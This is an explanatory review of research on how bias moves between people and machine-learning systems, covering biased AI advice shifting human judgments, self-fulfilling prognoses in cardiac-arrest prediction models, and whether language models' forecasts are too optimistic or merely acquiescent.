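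| Real source of the advice | Source that participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Own "more sad" answers, first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| Network | Person | 16.8% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Person | 11.3% | No trend (average 51.5%) |

Both the advice and its supposed source affected people's judgments. Slightly biased human answers had no visible effect when participants were told that they came from people, but participants' own judgments shifted towards sadness when they believed that the same kind of answers came from an AI. Glickman and Sharot suggest that participants expected an AI to be better at the task. If so, it was reasonable for them to learn from it, and their mistake was to overestimate the AI.

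Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, found no such effect of the source. They asked 295 people whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated, and gave them guidance that supposedly came from either an AI or other people. Half of the guidance was wrong. Participants agreed with the AI guidance on 48.4 faces and with the human guidance on 46.9, not a significant difference. This counts against any general claim that people defer to anything labelled AI. It is weaker evidence about the drift in the faces experiment, because the wrong guidance had no consistent direction for people to learn and Pearson and colleagues measured only agreement with the advice on screen.

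People can also acquire a bias that the machine did not learn from people. In a second task, Glickman and Sharot asked 120 participants what percentage of moving dots on a screen were going to the right. One of the algorithms advising them was programmed to overstate the figure by 25 points on average. Participants' own estimates went from 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high. In a follow-up where people worked only with this algorithm, and for longer, their bias reached 5 points. That was still only about a fifth of the algorithm's error, a much smaller share than with the faces. Participants thought that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large.

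Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. After looking at these pictures, participants chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 38.2% of trials, up from 32.4%. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such rise. The question has no agreed right answer, so the experiment shows more clearly that the pictures influenced participants' choices than that they led participants into error.

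### Whether the influence lasts, and whether warnings help

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, used a different task to replicate the finding that bias can pass from AI back to people. Participants played doctors who had to diagnose an invented disease from the colour of most of the cells in a tissue sample. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 samples but was always wrong about the ten with 60% dark and 40% light cells. The researchers then switched the AI off and had people classify 25 more samples alone.

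Their third experiment, with 243 people, included a group that never had the AI's advice. That group made few mistakes on the 60/40 samples, so the task was easy enough to do unaided. The error rates on those samples were:

| Group | While the AI gave advice | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI advice, with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| No AI advice at any point | 4% | 6% |

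After the advice stopped, people who had not been warned still made four times as many errors as the unassisted group. They also tended to extend the AI's mistake to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. The session took about 13 minutes, so the bias was observed for only a few minutes after the advice ended. Neither set of experiments included a follow-up a day or a week later.

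The warning was a short general statement that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. It hardly helped while the advice was on the screen. Afterwards, the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never had any advice, but nor did it differ significantly from the unwarned group. Vicente and Matute's second experiment provides better evidence. Among 198 people, those who read the warning made fewer errors on the biased cases overall.

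Warnings had no effect in a Cornell study of political opinions. According to The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026), the researchers gave chatbots a slant on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking, and participants' views moved towards it whether or not they knew about the bias. The difference may be because a warned person can check an AI's diagnosis by looking at the cells again, but can't check an opinion on the death penalty that way.

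People may also adopt a bias more easily if they already lean that way. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 782 people, who chose character traits for unfamiliar men and women, first alone and then with supposed AI advice. Advice that fitted gender stereotypes strengthened people's initial stereotyping. Advice that contradicted the stereotypes cancelled and even reversed it, but had less influence. People could see the advice while making their second choices, so the experiments don't show whether their own judgement had changed.

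Glickman and Sharot describe their result as a feedback loop, but they tested only one round of it and didn't train a second network on the people whose answers had reached 61% sad. Those answers would probably have made the new network even more biased. In real life, the loop could close wherever people check labels suggested by an AI, a kind of work examined in *Bias in the Loop* (2025). The bias wouldn't necessarily grow, though. People who judged faces without a machine lost most of their initial bias with practice, and in the task with moving dots, an accurate algorithm made people's estimates more accurate. A network trained on the true answers might well have done the same for people judging the faces.

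## Prognosis after cardiac arrest, where pessimism shapes the record

The network that judged faces learned from people's opinions. Doctors' expectations can also affect the outcomes in hospital records, such as whether a patient woke up or died, which makes these records less safe as training data than they look. If doctors stop treatment because they expect a patient to do badly, and the patient dies, the record is accurate, but their expectation helped cause the death.

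*Can we learn from hidden mistakes* illustrates this with Hans, an imagined 62-year-old patient whose heart stops. Doctors restart it, but he remains in a coma. Tests over the next few days suggest severe brain damage, and his doctors expect that if he ever wakes, his quality of life will be extremely poor. They and his family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may have been reasonable, but if the prognosis (the forecast of how he would do) was wrong, nobody can find out. This is a self-fulfilling prognosis, a forecast that brings about the outcome it predicts.

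### How the record goes wrong

Suppose 100 comatose patients arrive at a hospital, and 20 of them would recover with full care. Doctors withdraw life support from 50 patients, including 10 of those 20. The other 10 recover, so the hospital records a recovery rate of 10%, where full care would have given 20%.

A model trained on these records can also learn a false warning sign. Suppose the doctors chose the 50 patients because of a test result they considered a bad sign. With full care, 10 of the 50 patients with this result would have recovered, and so would 10 of the 50 without it, so the test does not predict recovery. In the records, however, nobody with the result recovers and 20% of the others do, so the model will predict those rates for the two groups.

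This model would do well on the usual measure, AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who recovered than to a random patient who didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUC is 0.78 on the hospital's records, but it would be 0.5 if everyone had received full care.

An employer can see that it has no results for the applicants it rejected, but a hospital has a definite result for every patient, and a death after withdrawal of life support looks the same in the record as a death that no treatment could have prevented. These deaths can mislead doctors as well as models. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, point out that doctors refine their judgement through experience, and each of these deaths seems to confirm that the prognosis was right.

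### How many might have recovered

Elmer and colleagues tried to estimate what the records can't show. They studied 2,391 patients who were comatose after cardiac arrest and were treated at one US centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 were either brain-dead or still unresponsive at discharge. The other 1,431 had uncertain prospects: 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis, and 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, though doctors might have withheld some treatments from them.

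A panel of 38 international experts reviewed the uncertain cases, usually three or four to a case. Each expert independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

| Estimated chance of recovery | Cases where at least one expert put it this high | Cases where every expert did |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 63.8% | 15.9% |
| 5% or more | 31.0% | 4.9% |
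| 10% or more | 14.2% | 1.3% |

For 63.8% of these patients, at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more. This doesn't mean that 64% would have recovered; the median estimate was below 1%.

Nobody can check these estimates against real outcomes. The experts knew that the patients had died, and they had built up their expertise without learning what would have happened to such patients. Experts from the treating hospital gave somewhat lower estimates than outsiders. When Elmer and colleagues slipped in 30 patients who had recovered, the experts generally recognised their good prospects, but this doesn't show that they can tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance. From the data alone, the share of good outcomes in the whole group could be anywhere from 26%, if every uncertain patient was beyond help, to 86%, if all of them would have recovered.

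In *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (2025), Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues used real outcomes from places where doctors rarely withdraw life support. They took 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn support more than 72 hours after the arrest, at least partly because of a poor neurological prognosis. They looked for similar patients in a Korean registry and an Italian study, matching them on characteristics such as age, the time taken to restart the heart and how many of the warning signs in European guidelines they had.

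Among patients with two or more of these signs, none of the 133 Korean or 69 Italian matches had a good outcome, meaning independence in basic daily activities, after six months. When Lagebrant and colleagues matched patients regardless of how many signs they had, 18% of the Korean matches and 26% of the Italian matches had a good outcome, but only one of the matched patients from the trials did.

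After adjusting for differences in risk, Lagebrant and colleagues estimated that 17% to 18% of all patients in the withdrawal group would have had a good outcome with continued care. Their abstract gives the 18% as a figure only for patients with an uncertain prognosis, but the calculation covers the whole group. No patient with two or more signs had a good outcome, so the share among the other patients was probably higher than 18%.

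These figures are far more hopeful than the expert panel's. One reason may be that the patients differed. Elmer and colleagues included many people who died of organ failure within hours, while Lagebrant and colleagues included only people who had survived for at least three days, most of them with a cardiac cause of arrest. The matching may also have missed something that doctors saw at the bedside, which would make the estimate too high. Or the experts may share the pessimism of the doctors whose cases they reviewed. The evidence suggests that some withdrawals deprived patients of a real chance of recovery, but it doesn't establish how many.

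### What models learn from these deaths

Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023), in *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest*, compared two ways of treating these deaths in training data, using records of 1,254 comatose patients from two US medical centres. Of these patients, 29% woke. One model counted every patient who died after withdrawal as having failed to wake. The other censored those patients, using their records up to the withdrawal and treating what would have happened next as unknown.

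The first model was consistently more pessimistic than the second about the patients most likely to have life support withdrawn. This is close to a direct test of transmission, because changing how the data represented doctors' decisions changed the predictions. The second model may still be wrong, because censoring assumes that the patients who died after withdrawal would have done as well as similar patients whose treatment continued. If doctors had good reasons for withdrawing treatment that the data don't contain, the second model is too optimistic.

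The choice of method for handling unknown outcomes can greatly change a patient's predicted chance of recovery. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, trained models using ten such methods. All ten performed similarly on patients whose outcomes were known. But for 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted a chance of more than 10%. The usual accuracy checks can't show which model is right for these patients, because they use only patients with known outcomes, on whom the models largely agree.

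Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* that a model which counts all these deaths as failures to recover mostly learns when doctors limited treatment in the past. Recent research models typically still train on the outcomes hospitals recorded.

### How a harmful model can stay accurate

A model can also create a self-fulfilling prognosis where none existed before. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simple case in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. Two groups of patients differ in one feature. Before using the model, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same, and in both periods each group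 includes some patients who have the outcome and some who don't.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it:

$$\text{AUC}(\pi_f) \ge \text{AUC}(\pi_0)$$

Here *π<sub>0</sub>* is the old treatment policy and *π<sub>f</sub>* is the policy based on the model. If the outcome is a good one, such as survival, and the treatment never makes it less likely in either group, the model is certain to be self-fulfilling. It is also harmful if it takes treatment away from a group that the treatment was helping:

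$$p(Y_1 = 1 \mid X = x) > p(Y_0 = 1 \mid X = x)$$

The left side is the chance of survival with treatment for patients with feature *x*, and the right side is their chance without it.

Their example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so a hospital might spare them the side effects by reserving the treatment for patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital would stop treating the patients who benefit most.

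Some invented numbers show why the AUC rises. Suppose that when everyone gets radiotherapy, 30 of 50 patients with slow tumours and 20 of 50 with fast tumours survive for six months. The model ranks the slow group as more likely to survive and has an AUC of 0.60. The hospital then stops treating the fast group, and only 10 of them survive. Ten more patients have died, but the AUC rises to 0.71 because the gap in survival between the groups has widened. Conversely, a model that leads doctors to treat high-risk patients successfully may seem to get worse, because the deaths it predicted don't occur.

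Calibration, another common check, would catch the problem in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted 40% survival for the fast group and only 20% survived. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model well calibrated before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions, because either treatment hasn't changed or it has changed only where the change makes no difference to outcomes.

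Cardiac arrest doesn't fit the theorem exactly, because doctors already withdraw life support from some patients and not others, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such mixed policies to future work. But if the invented hospital adopts the model trained on its own records, doctors will go on withdrawing support from patients with the ominous test result, and none of those patients will recover, as predicted. The AUC stays at 0.78 and the calibration is perfect, yet ten people in every hundred who could have recovered still die.

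The model could also amplify doctors' pessimism. If doctors used to withdraw support from most patients with a certain test result, a model with a fixed threshold might recommend it for all of them, much as the network learned to answer "sad" every time from data with only a slight majority of "sad" answers. *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (2023) warns that pessimistic predictions by doctors and models can reinforce each other. It also notes that a once-correct prognosis can become self-fulfilling when medicine improves. If a new treatment could save patients who would previously have died, a model trained on old deaths may discourage doctors from trying it.

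### When the pessimism is justified

Many predictions of a poor outcome are right. Lagebrant and colleagues concluded that the risk of a self-fulfilling prognosis was negligible for patients with two or more warning signs, who made up 61% of their withdrawal group. In 69% of the cases the expert panel reviewed, every expert put the chance of recovery below 5%.

Withdrawal can also be the right choice when recovery is possible. Families may base the decision on what the patient would have wanted, how disabled the patient might be, or how much more intensive care the patient could bear. Radboudumc's *Bias in research on neuroprognostication* describes the usual defence of withdrawal, which is that without it some patients would stay alive in conditions they would never have accepted. Lagebrant and colleagues' data support this concern. They estimated that 23% of the patients with two or more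 signs would have survived with continued care, all with severe disability.

I find this a good defence of many of the decisions, but it doesn't correct the data. Suppose a family asks doctors to stop treatment because the patient would have hated to live with a disability. If the records count that death as a failure to wake, they are wrong about the patient's chances, even though the decision was right. A model trained on them may then give too low an estimate to the next family, who might have accepted the disability.

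### Getting better evidence

Data from places where doctors rarely withdraw life support, such as Korea and Italy, come closest to showing what happens when care continues. But doctors there may still treat patients less intensively when they expect a poor outcome, and the patients and hospitals differ from those elsewhere.

Waiting longer before deciding would also help. European guidelines recommend postponing the prognosis until at least 72 hours after the arrest. In *Differentiating Late Awakeners from Non-Awakeners in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors*, 9.4% of patients still comatose at 72 hours eventually woke, possibly because their sedatives wore off slowly. In a different group, studied in *Distinct Trajectories of Consciousness Recovery During Targeted Temperature Management*, a third of the patients with good outcomes were late awakeners. Some trials now enforce a delay. The protocol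 in *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* forbids withdrawing life support for a presumed poor outcome before a formal assessment at 72 hours, with a few exceptions such as an advance directive. But delay isn't enough by itself, since half of the withdrawals that Lagebrant and colleagues studied took place after 143 hours or more.

Researchers can also use censoring to build models that predict what would happen under continued care. *Neurological Prognostication of Post-Cardiac-Arrest Coma Patients Using EEG Data* (2023) uses a related method, which treats withdrawal as a separate outcome that hides whether the patient would have woken. Shen and colleagues instead added the expert panel's estimates to their training data. This brought the model closer to the experts on uncertain cases but generally made it less accurate on patients with known outcomes. Their approach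 also replaces the treating doctors' pessimism with whatever bias the experts have.

For a model already in use, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. The trial would measure the harm directly, without relying on the model's accuracy. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) adds that evaluators must specify how a model changes care, because doctors can override its recommendations.

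The evidence that models learn this pessimism comes from research models trained on past records. None of these studies examined a model that doctors were using to decide about life support. Any deployed model that counts deaths after life support is withdrawn as failures to recover could learn the bias, but these studies don't show that a particular deployed model has it or has led to a patient's death.

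## Whether language models are optimistic about the future

The cardiac arrest models forecast one outcome from one kind of record, whereas language models will forecast almost anything a user asks about. Language models learned from text that people wrote, and if that text is too hopeful, their forecasts might be too. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) reports that most models are optimistic, but its score measures something other than optimism, and comparisons with real events give the claim much weaker support.

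### A test without known answers

Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios about study, business, work projects, everyday life, health habits and public policy. In one, a student has attended most classes and reviewed the material for an exam, but some topics still feel unfamiliar. The model gives the probability that the student passes, as a whole number from 0 to 100. In a separate request, it gives the probability that the student does not pass. The student must either pass or not pass, so the two answers should add up to 100.

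For each scenario, Cho and Koshiyama calculate a score they call Skew:

$$\text{Skew} = s^+ - (100 - s^-)$$

Here *s<sup>+</sup>* is the model's estimate for success and *s<sup>−</sup>* its estimate for failure. Under this method, a model is optimistic if its average score is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. The method is appealing because it doesn't require knowing the student's real chances.

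The researchers tested 16 models from eight providers and asked each model every question five to ten times. Every model's average differed clearly from zero. Fourteen scores were positive, ranging from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had the only negative scores, although Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1.

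When a scenario stated the true rate, such as a 25% acceptance rate, every model repeated it, so the imbalance appears only when a model has to estimate the chances itself. The direction of the imbalance stayed the same when Cho and Koshiyama reworded the instructions, changed how much randomness the model used, or made the scenario about "you" or a friend. When they warned OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had scored +10.0, that AI systems tend to be too optimistic, its average estimate fell by only 3.6 points.

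### What the score measures

The formula can be rearranged:

$$\text{Skew} = s^+ + s^- - 100$$

The score is the sum of the two estimates minus 100. It shows whether a model's estimates add up to more or less than 100, not whether the model predicts success too often.

Suppose the student's chances are actually even. A model that answers 80% for passing and 20% for failing is far too optimistic but scores zero, while one that answers 60% for both overrates whatever it is asked about and scores +20. Cho and Koshiyama open their paper with a model that gives a start-up a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, which is pessimistic by their formula because it scores −15. In a similar case in their appendix, GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing, and they label this pair pessimistic because it scores −8.

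A little algebra shows that the problem is general. Let *p* be the true chance of success in percent, *o* the model's optimism, and *a* its tendency to overrate whatever the question asks about. Any pair of answers fits these two equations for some *o* and *a*:

$$s^+ = p + o + a \qquad\qquad s^- = (100 - p) - o + a$$

Adding them and subtracting 100 leaves

$$\text{Skew} = 2a$$

so the optimism cancels out. An uneven kind of optimism can affect the score, but in either direction. A model that overrates success by 10 points and is right about failure scores +10, while one that is right about success and underrates failure by 10 points scores −10. Both are too hopeful.

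The same algebra undermines the test with the warning. A model that followed the warning perfectly would lower its estimates of success and raise its estimates of failure by the same amount, leaving its score unchanged. An unchanged score is therefore not evidence that the model remained optimistic after the warning.

Besides the total, Cho and Koshiyama report how far six models' average answers about success and failure lie from 50. The table below converts those figures back into percentages. The last column averages each model's stated chance of success with the chance implied by its answer about failure. This average equals *p* + *o* in the notation above, because *a* cancels out.

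| Model | Average answer for success | Average answer for failure | Score | Combined estimate of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

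Cho and Koshiyama conclude from these figures that GPT-5.4-mini inflates both estimates and is not truly optimistic. The point applies to other models too. Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 count as optimistic because they give high chances of failure. Haiku and Sonnet have the same combined estimate, although Haiku is scored as optimistic and Sonnet as pessimistic. The six models' scores span 21 points, but their combined estimates span only about 5, so they hardly differ in how hopeful they are. Nobody knows the true average for these scenarios, so we can't tell whether any of the six are too hopeful.

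The decomposition and the controls still support a narrower finding, that each model is inconsistent in a stable and characteristic way. This matters in practice because the answer depends on how the question is worded. GPT-5.4-mini gives a plan a 57% chance of success on average when asked whether it will succeed, but a 56% chance of failure when asked whether it will fail. The control with "you" and "a friend" also makes it unlikely that the models were flattering users about their prospects. None of the controls separates optimism from a tendency to overrate the likelihood of whatever outcome the question mentions.

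A side experiment complicates both explanations, because whatever inflates the models' probabilities does not also inflate their recommendations. Seven models rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they would recommend an action and how strongly they would recommend its alternative. The score was the sum of the two ratings minus 100. Six models had negative scores, which Cho and Koshiyama interpret as caution. But a cautious model would rate the action low and the alternative high, and so score about zero. Meta's Llama 3.3-70B scored −69.6, so its two ratings added up to only about 30 and it recommended neither course. A model that simply agreed with everything would have endorsed both.

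### The habit of agreeing

People who answer surveys tend to choose "yes" or "agree" whatever the question, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. A language model with the same tendency would overestimate how likely both success and failure are, and would look optimistic on Cho and Koshiyama's test.

One way to check is to ask questions in which neither outcome is better than the other. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for the probability that a certain label fitted an item and, separately, the probability that it didn't. For Jev, a model that specialises in such decisions, the two added up to 105% on average rather than 100%. Jev in effect answered "yes" to both questions in 31 of 480 pairs and "no" to both in only one. So a positive score can arise even when there is no better outcome to hope for.

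Models can also lean towards "no". In the same test, Qwen3.8-27B answered "no" to both questions in 196 pairs and "yes" to both in only 4 when the researchers took its answers from its first-token probabilities. When they used probabilities that a model had written out, "yes" to both was the more common error, by 47 pairs to 10. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports on thousands of rewordings of questions about legal texts. According to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the models in that study leaned towards "no" in English, and the direction varies from model to model. The habit of agreeing is therefore a good candidate explanation for many positive scores, but not all language models have it.

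A resemblance to people also doesn't show where the habit came from. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that both people and GPT-4 give probabilities that break the rules for combining them. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, suggest that the errors have a similar statistical origin in both, in which case models would not have taken them from human text. The errors are also avoidable. Two of the seven frontier models in *Latent Coherence* (2026) gave probabilities that were consistent to within about 2 percentage points on average.

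### Forecasts checked against events

Optimism is easier to tell apart from a tendency to agree once the outcome is known. When asked whether a bad event will happen, an optimistic forecaster underestimates how likely it is, while one that tends to agree overestimates it.

*Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,007 forecasts from 12 models with the outcomes of 31 yes-or-no questions in a public tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. On average, the models gave "yes" a 57% chance, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. "Yes" was not always good news, since the questions covered subjects such as conflict in the Middle East, interest rates and literary prizes, and Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models tended to say yes out of a habit of agreeing. The sample is too small to settle much, because the forecasts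 implied about 18 events and a shortfall of four could easily be luck.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. All three overestimated the probability of "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points respectively. Some of the models may have had the results in their training data, but that would have made their errors smaller.

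Spiro also broke down the models' average error by subject, for a smaller set of 259 questions, and compared it with the errors that human forecasters on the site made before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022:

| Subject | Models' average error | Human forecasters' average error |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | +25 points | +25 points |
| Society | +17 points | +13 points |
| Health | +12 points | −2 points |
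| Economics | +8 points | 0 points |
| Geopolitics | +7 points | +7 points |

Spiro didn't sort the questions by whether "yes" would be good news. But forecasting questions about health and geopolitics often concern disease and war, and the models overrated "yes" there too, which optimism alone would not predict. The largest error was in technology, where "yes" often means that something has been achieved, so the models may have some optimism as well as a general lean towards "yes".

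Spiro argues that the models inherited human biases from their training data, because the models' errors follow a similar pattern to those of human forecasters (a correlation of 0.87). The errors match closely in technology. But the correlation is based on five subjects, one of them with only 16 questions from the earlier period, and it just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053). It also doesn't reflect the size of the errors. Human forecasters had almost no bias on health or economics, while the models had a clear one. The biases could plausibly have come from the training data, but nobody has changed that data to see whether the models' errors change with it.

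A third explanation for too many high forecasts is that the forecaster forgets how often the answer is "no". Most questions on forecasting sites resolve that way because each asks about a specific event, and specific events are usually unlikely. A forecaster who forgets this will overrate "yes" without being hopeful or agreeable. Reversing the question, to ask whether the event will not happen, helps to separate these explanations. A forecaster who expects too much change will underrate the chance that nothing happens, while one who tends to agree with the question will overrate it. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) reports that in such a test an older model gave low probabilities both to the events and to their reversals, which is the opposite of agreeing.

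*Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) found that language models overestimated the probability of a harmful event, the capture of territory in the war in Ukraine. The average overestimate was 2.0 percentage points for models without access to news. With English-language news, it rose to 3.4 points, close to the prediction market's error of 3.5 points. The models' reasoning covered what would follow "if Russia succeeds" 60 times, but never what would follow if Ukraine did. Because the news changed the forecasts, some of the bias came from how people write about the war. The bias is not well described as optimism, and it accounted for less than a tenth of the models' total error.

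The way researchers ask for a forecast can turn a model's overconfidence into underconfidence. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), models were mostly overconfident about events they considered likely. But when the researchers asked for the forecast as a story, two Claude Sonnet models gave only about a 50% chance to events that happened 80% of the time.

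Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested the two models that Cho and Koshiyama call pessimistic, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, on more than a thousand resolved questions each from the betting site Polymarket. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Opus 4.6 scored 0.192 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.189, making them about as accurate as their predecessors, which scored 0.183 and 0.186. Giving every question the same average probability would have scored about 0.216. Because squaring removes the sign of each error, these scores can't show whether the two models' forecasts were too low.

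### Their own success and their own time

Weinstein asked students to compare their own prospects with other people's. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) adapts this idea by asking a model how likely an event is for itself and for an abstract person. A gap between the answers isn't necessarily an error, since a program and a person face different odds. A better test is to ask a model whether it will complete a task and then let it try.

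Language models are usually too optimistic about their own performance. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it, and every model overestimated its success rate. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested models on tasks carried out by typing commands into a computer. The predicted success rate exceeded the real one by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

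This could reflect either optimism or a habit of agreeing, because success is both the good outcome and the one named in the question. Weak sensitivity to difficulty may also contribute. On a harder set of tasks in *Blind Spots*, the models lowered their predictions, but by less than their success rates fell. A model that gives similar estimates for every task will look optimistic whenever the tasks are hard for it, and more tasks are hard for small models. Asking some of the models for their chance of failure would help to separate these causes.

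Asking for time estimates avoids the problem, because the model answers with a number of minutes and has no statement to agree with. It also allows a comparison with people, who tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, a well-known bias called the planning fallacy. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three recent models to predict how long they would need for each of 222 tasks, including programming, web research and exam questions. They then timed the models on the same tasks without a time limit.

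| Model | Forecasts that were too long | Median forecast | Median actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 minutes | 13 minutes |

All three erred in the opposite direction to people, and earlier models made larger errors. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that, for tasks that took only seconds, GPT-5's estimates were typically 6 times too long and GPT-4o's were nearly 4 times too long. Two small open models tended to underestimate, but their estimates were almost unrelated to the real times.

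Garikaparthi's explanation is that models have information from text about how long tasks take people, but none about their own speed. If so, human text caused the error without passing on a human bias, because the durations may be right for people but the model applies them to its own, much faster work. Newer models seem to partly account for their speed. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that Claude Fable 5 estimated a skilled professional would take about four times as long as it would, and GPT-5.6 Sol estimated about three times as long.

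*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) reports that several models became more prone to the planning fallacy when a user's earlier messages displayed it. A model that normally overestimates how long it will take might therefore give too short an estimate if the user has already been unrealistic about a deadline.

### Where a tilt could come from

Cho and Koshiyama also studied how training affects their score by comparing eleven base models with the chat versions that developers made from them through post-training. Each pair shares its design and pretraining, so a difference in score should come from post-training.

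| Model | Base score | Chat score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
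| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered the score of all five models in Alibaba's Qwen family and raised the score of all four in Meta's Llama family. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all five Qwen scores falling would be 1 in 32, and of all four Llama scores rising, 1 in 16. Some of the base scores are unreliable because the two larger Llama base models gave a usable answer only about 60% of the time, and the Mistral base model only 11% of the time. Still, most of the shifts are large, and there is good evidence that post-training affects the score.

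But the score that changed is the sum of the estimates for success and failure. The comparison shows that post-training can make a model overrate or underrate whichever outcome it is asked about. Without a separate average for each outcome, we can't tell whether the chat models became more optimistic.

Human optimism in the training text could cause a tilt. If it were the main source of these scores, the base models should all lean the same way, since they learned from large and probably overlapping collections of human writing. But six of the eleven base scores are positive and five are negative, which is hard to explain by a slant in the text they share. The models could still have picked up real optimism from the text, because the score wouldn't detect it.

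*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) suggests how optimism might enter language models. Scientists publish successes more readily than failures, so a model that learns from the literature may expect experiments to work too often. The paper proposes giving models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and comparing their forecasts with the results. It also predicts that data about failures would correct the bias. An experiment on that prediction would be a real test of whether models pick up the bias from the literature.

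Some evidence suggests that one kind of favourable judgement exists before post-training. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared models' judgements of whether research proposals were sound with experts' labels. The chat version of Qwen3.5-35B recognised 93% of the sound proposals but only 19% of the weak ones. Its base model's results were almost identical, so post-training is unlikely to be the only cause. When the researchers told the base model to be harsh, it recognised 99% of the weak proposals but only 3% of the sound ones. The model seems to have had a default answer that an instruction could reverse, and little ability to tell good proposals from bad.

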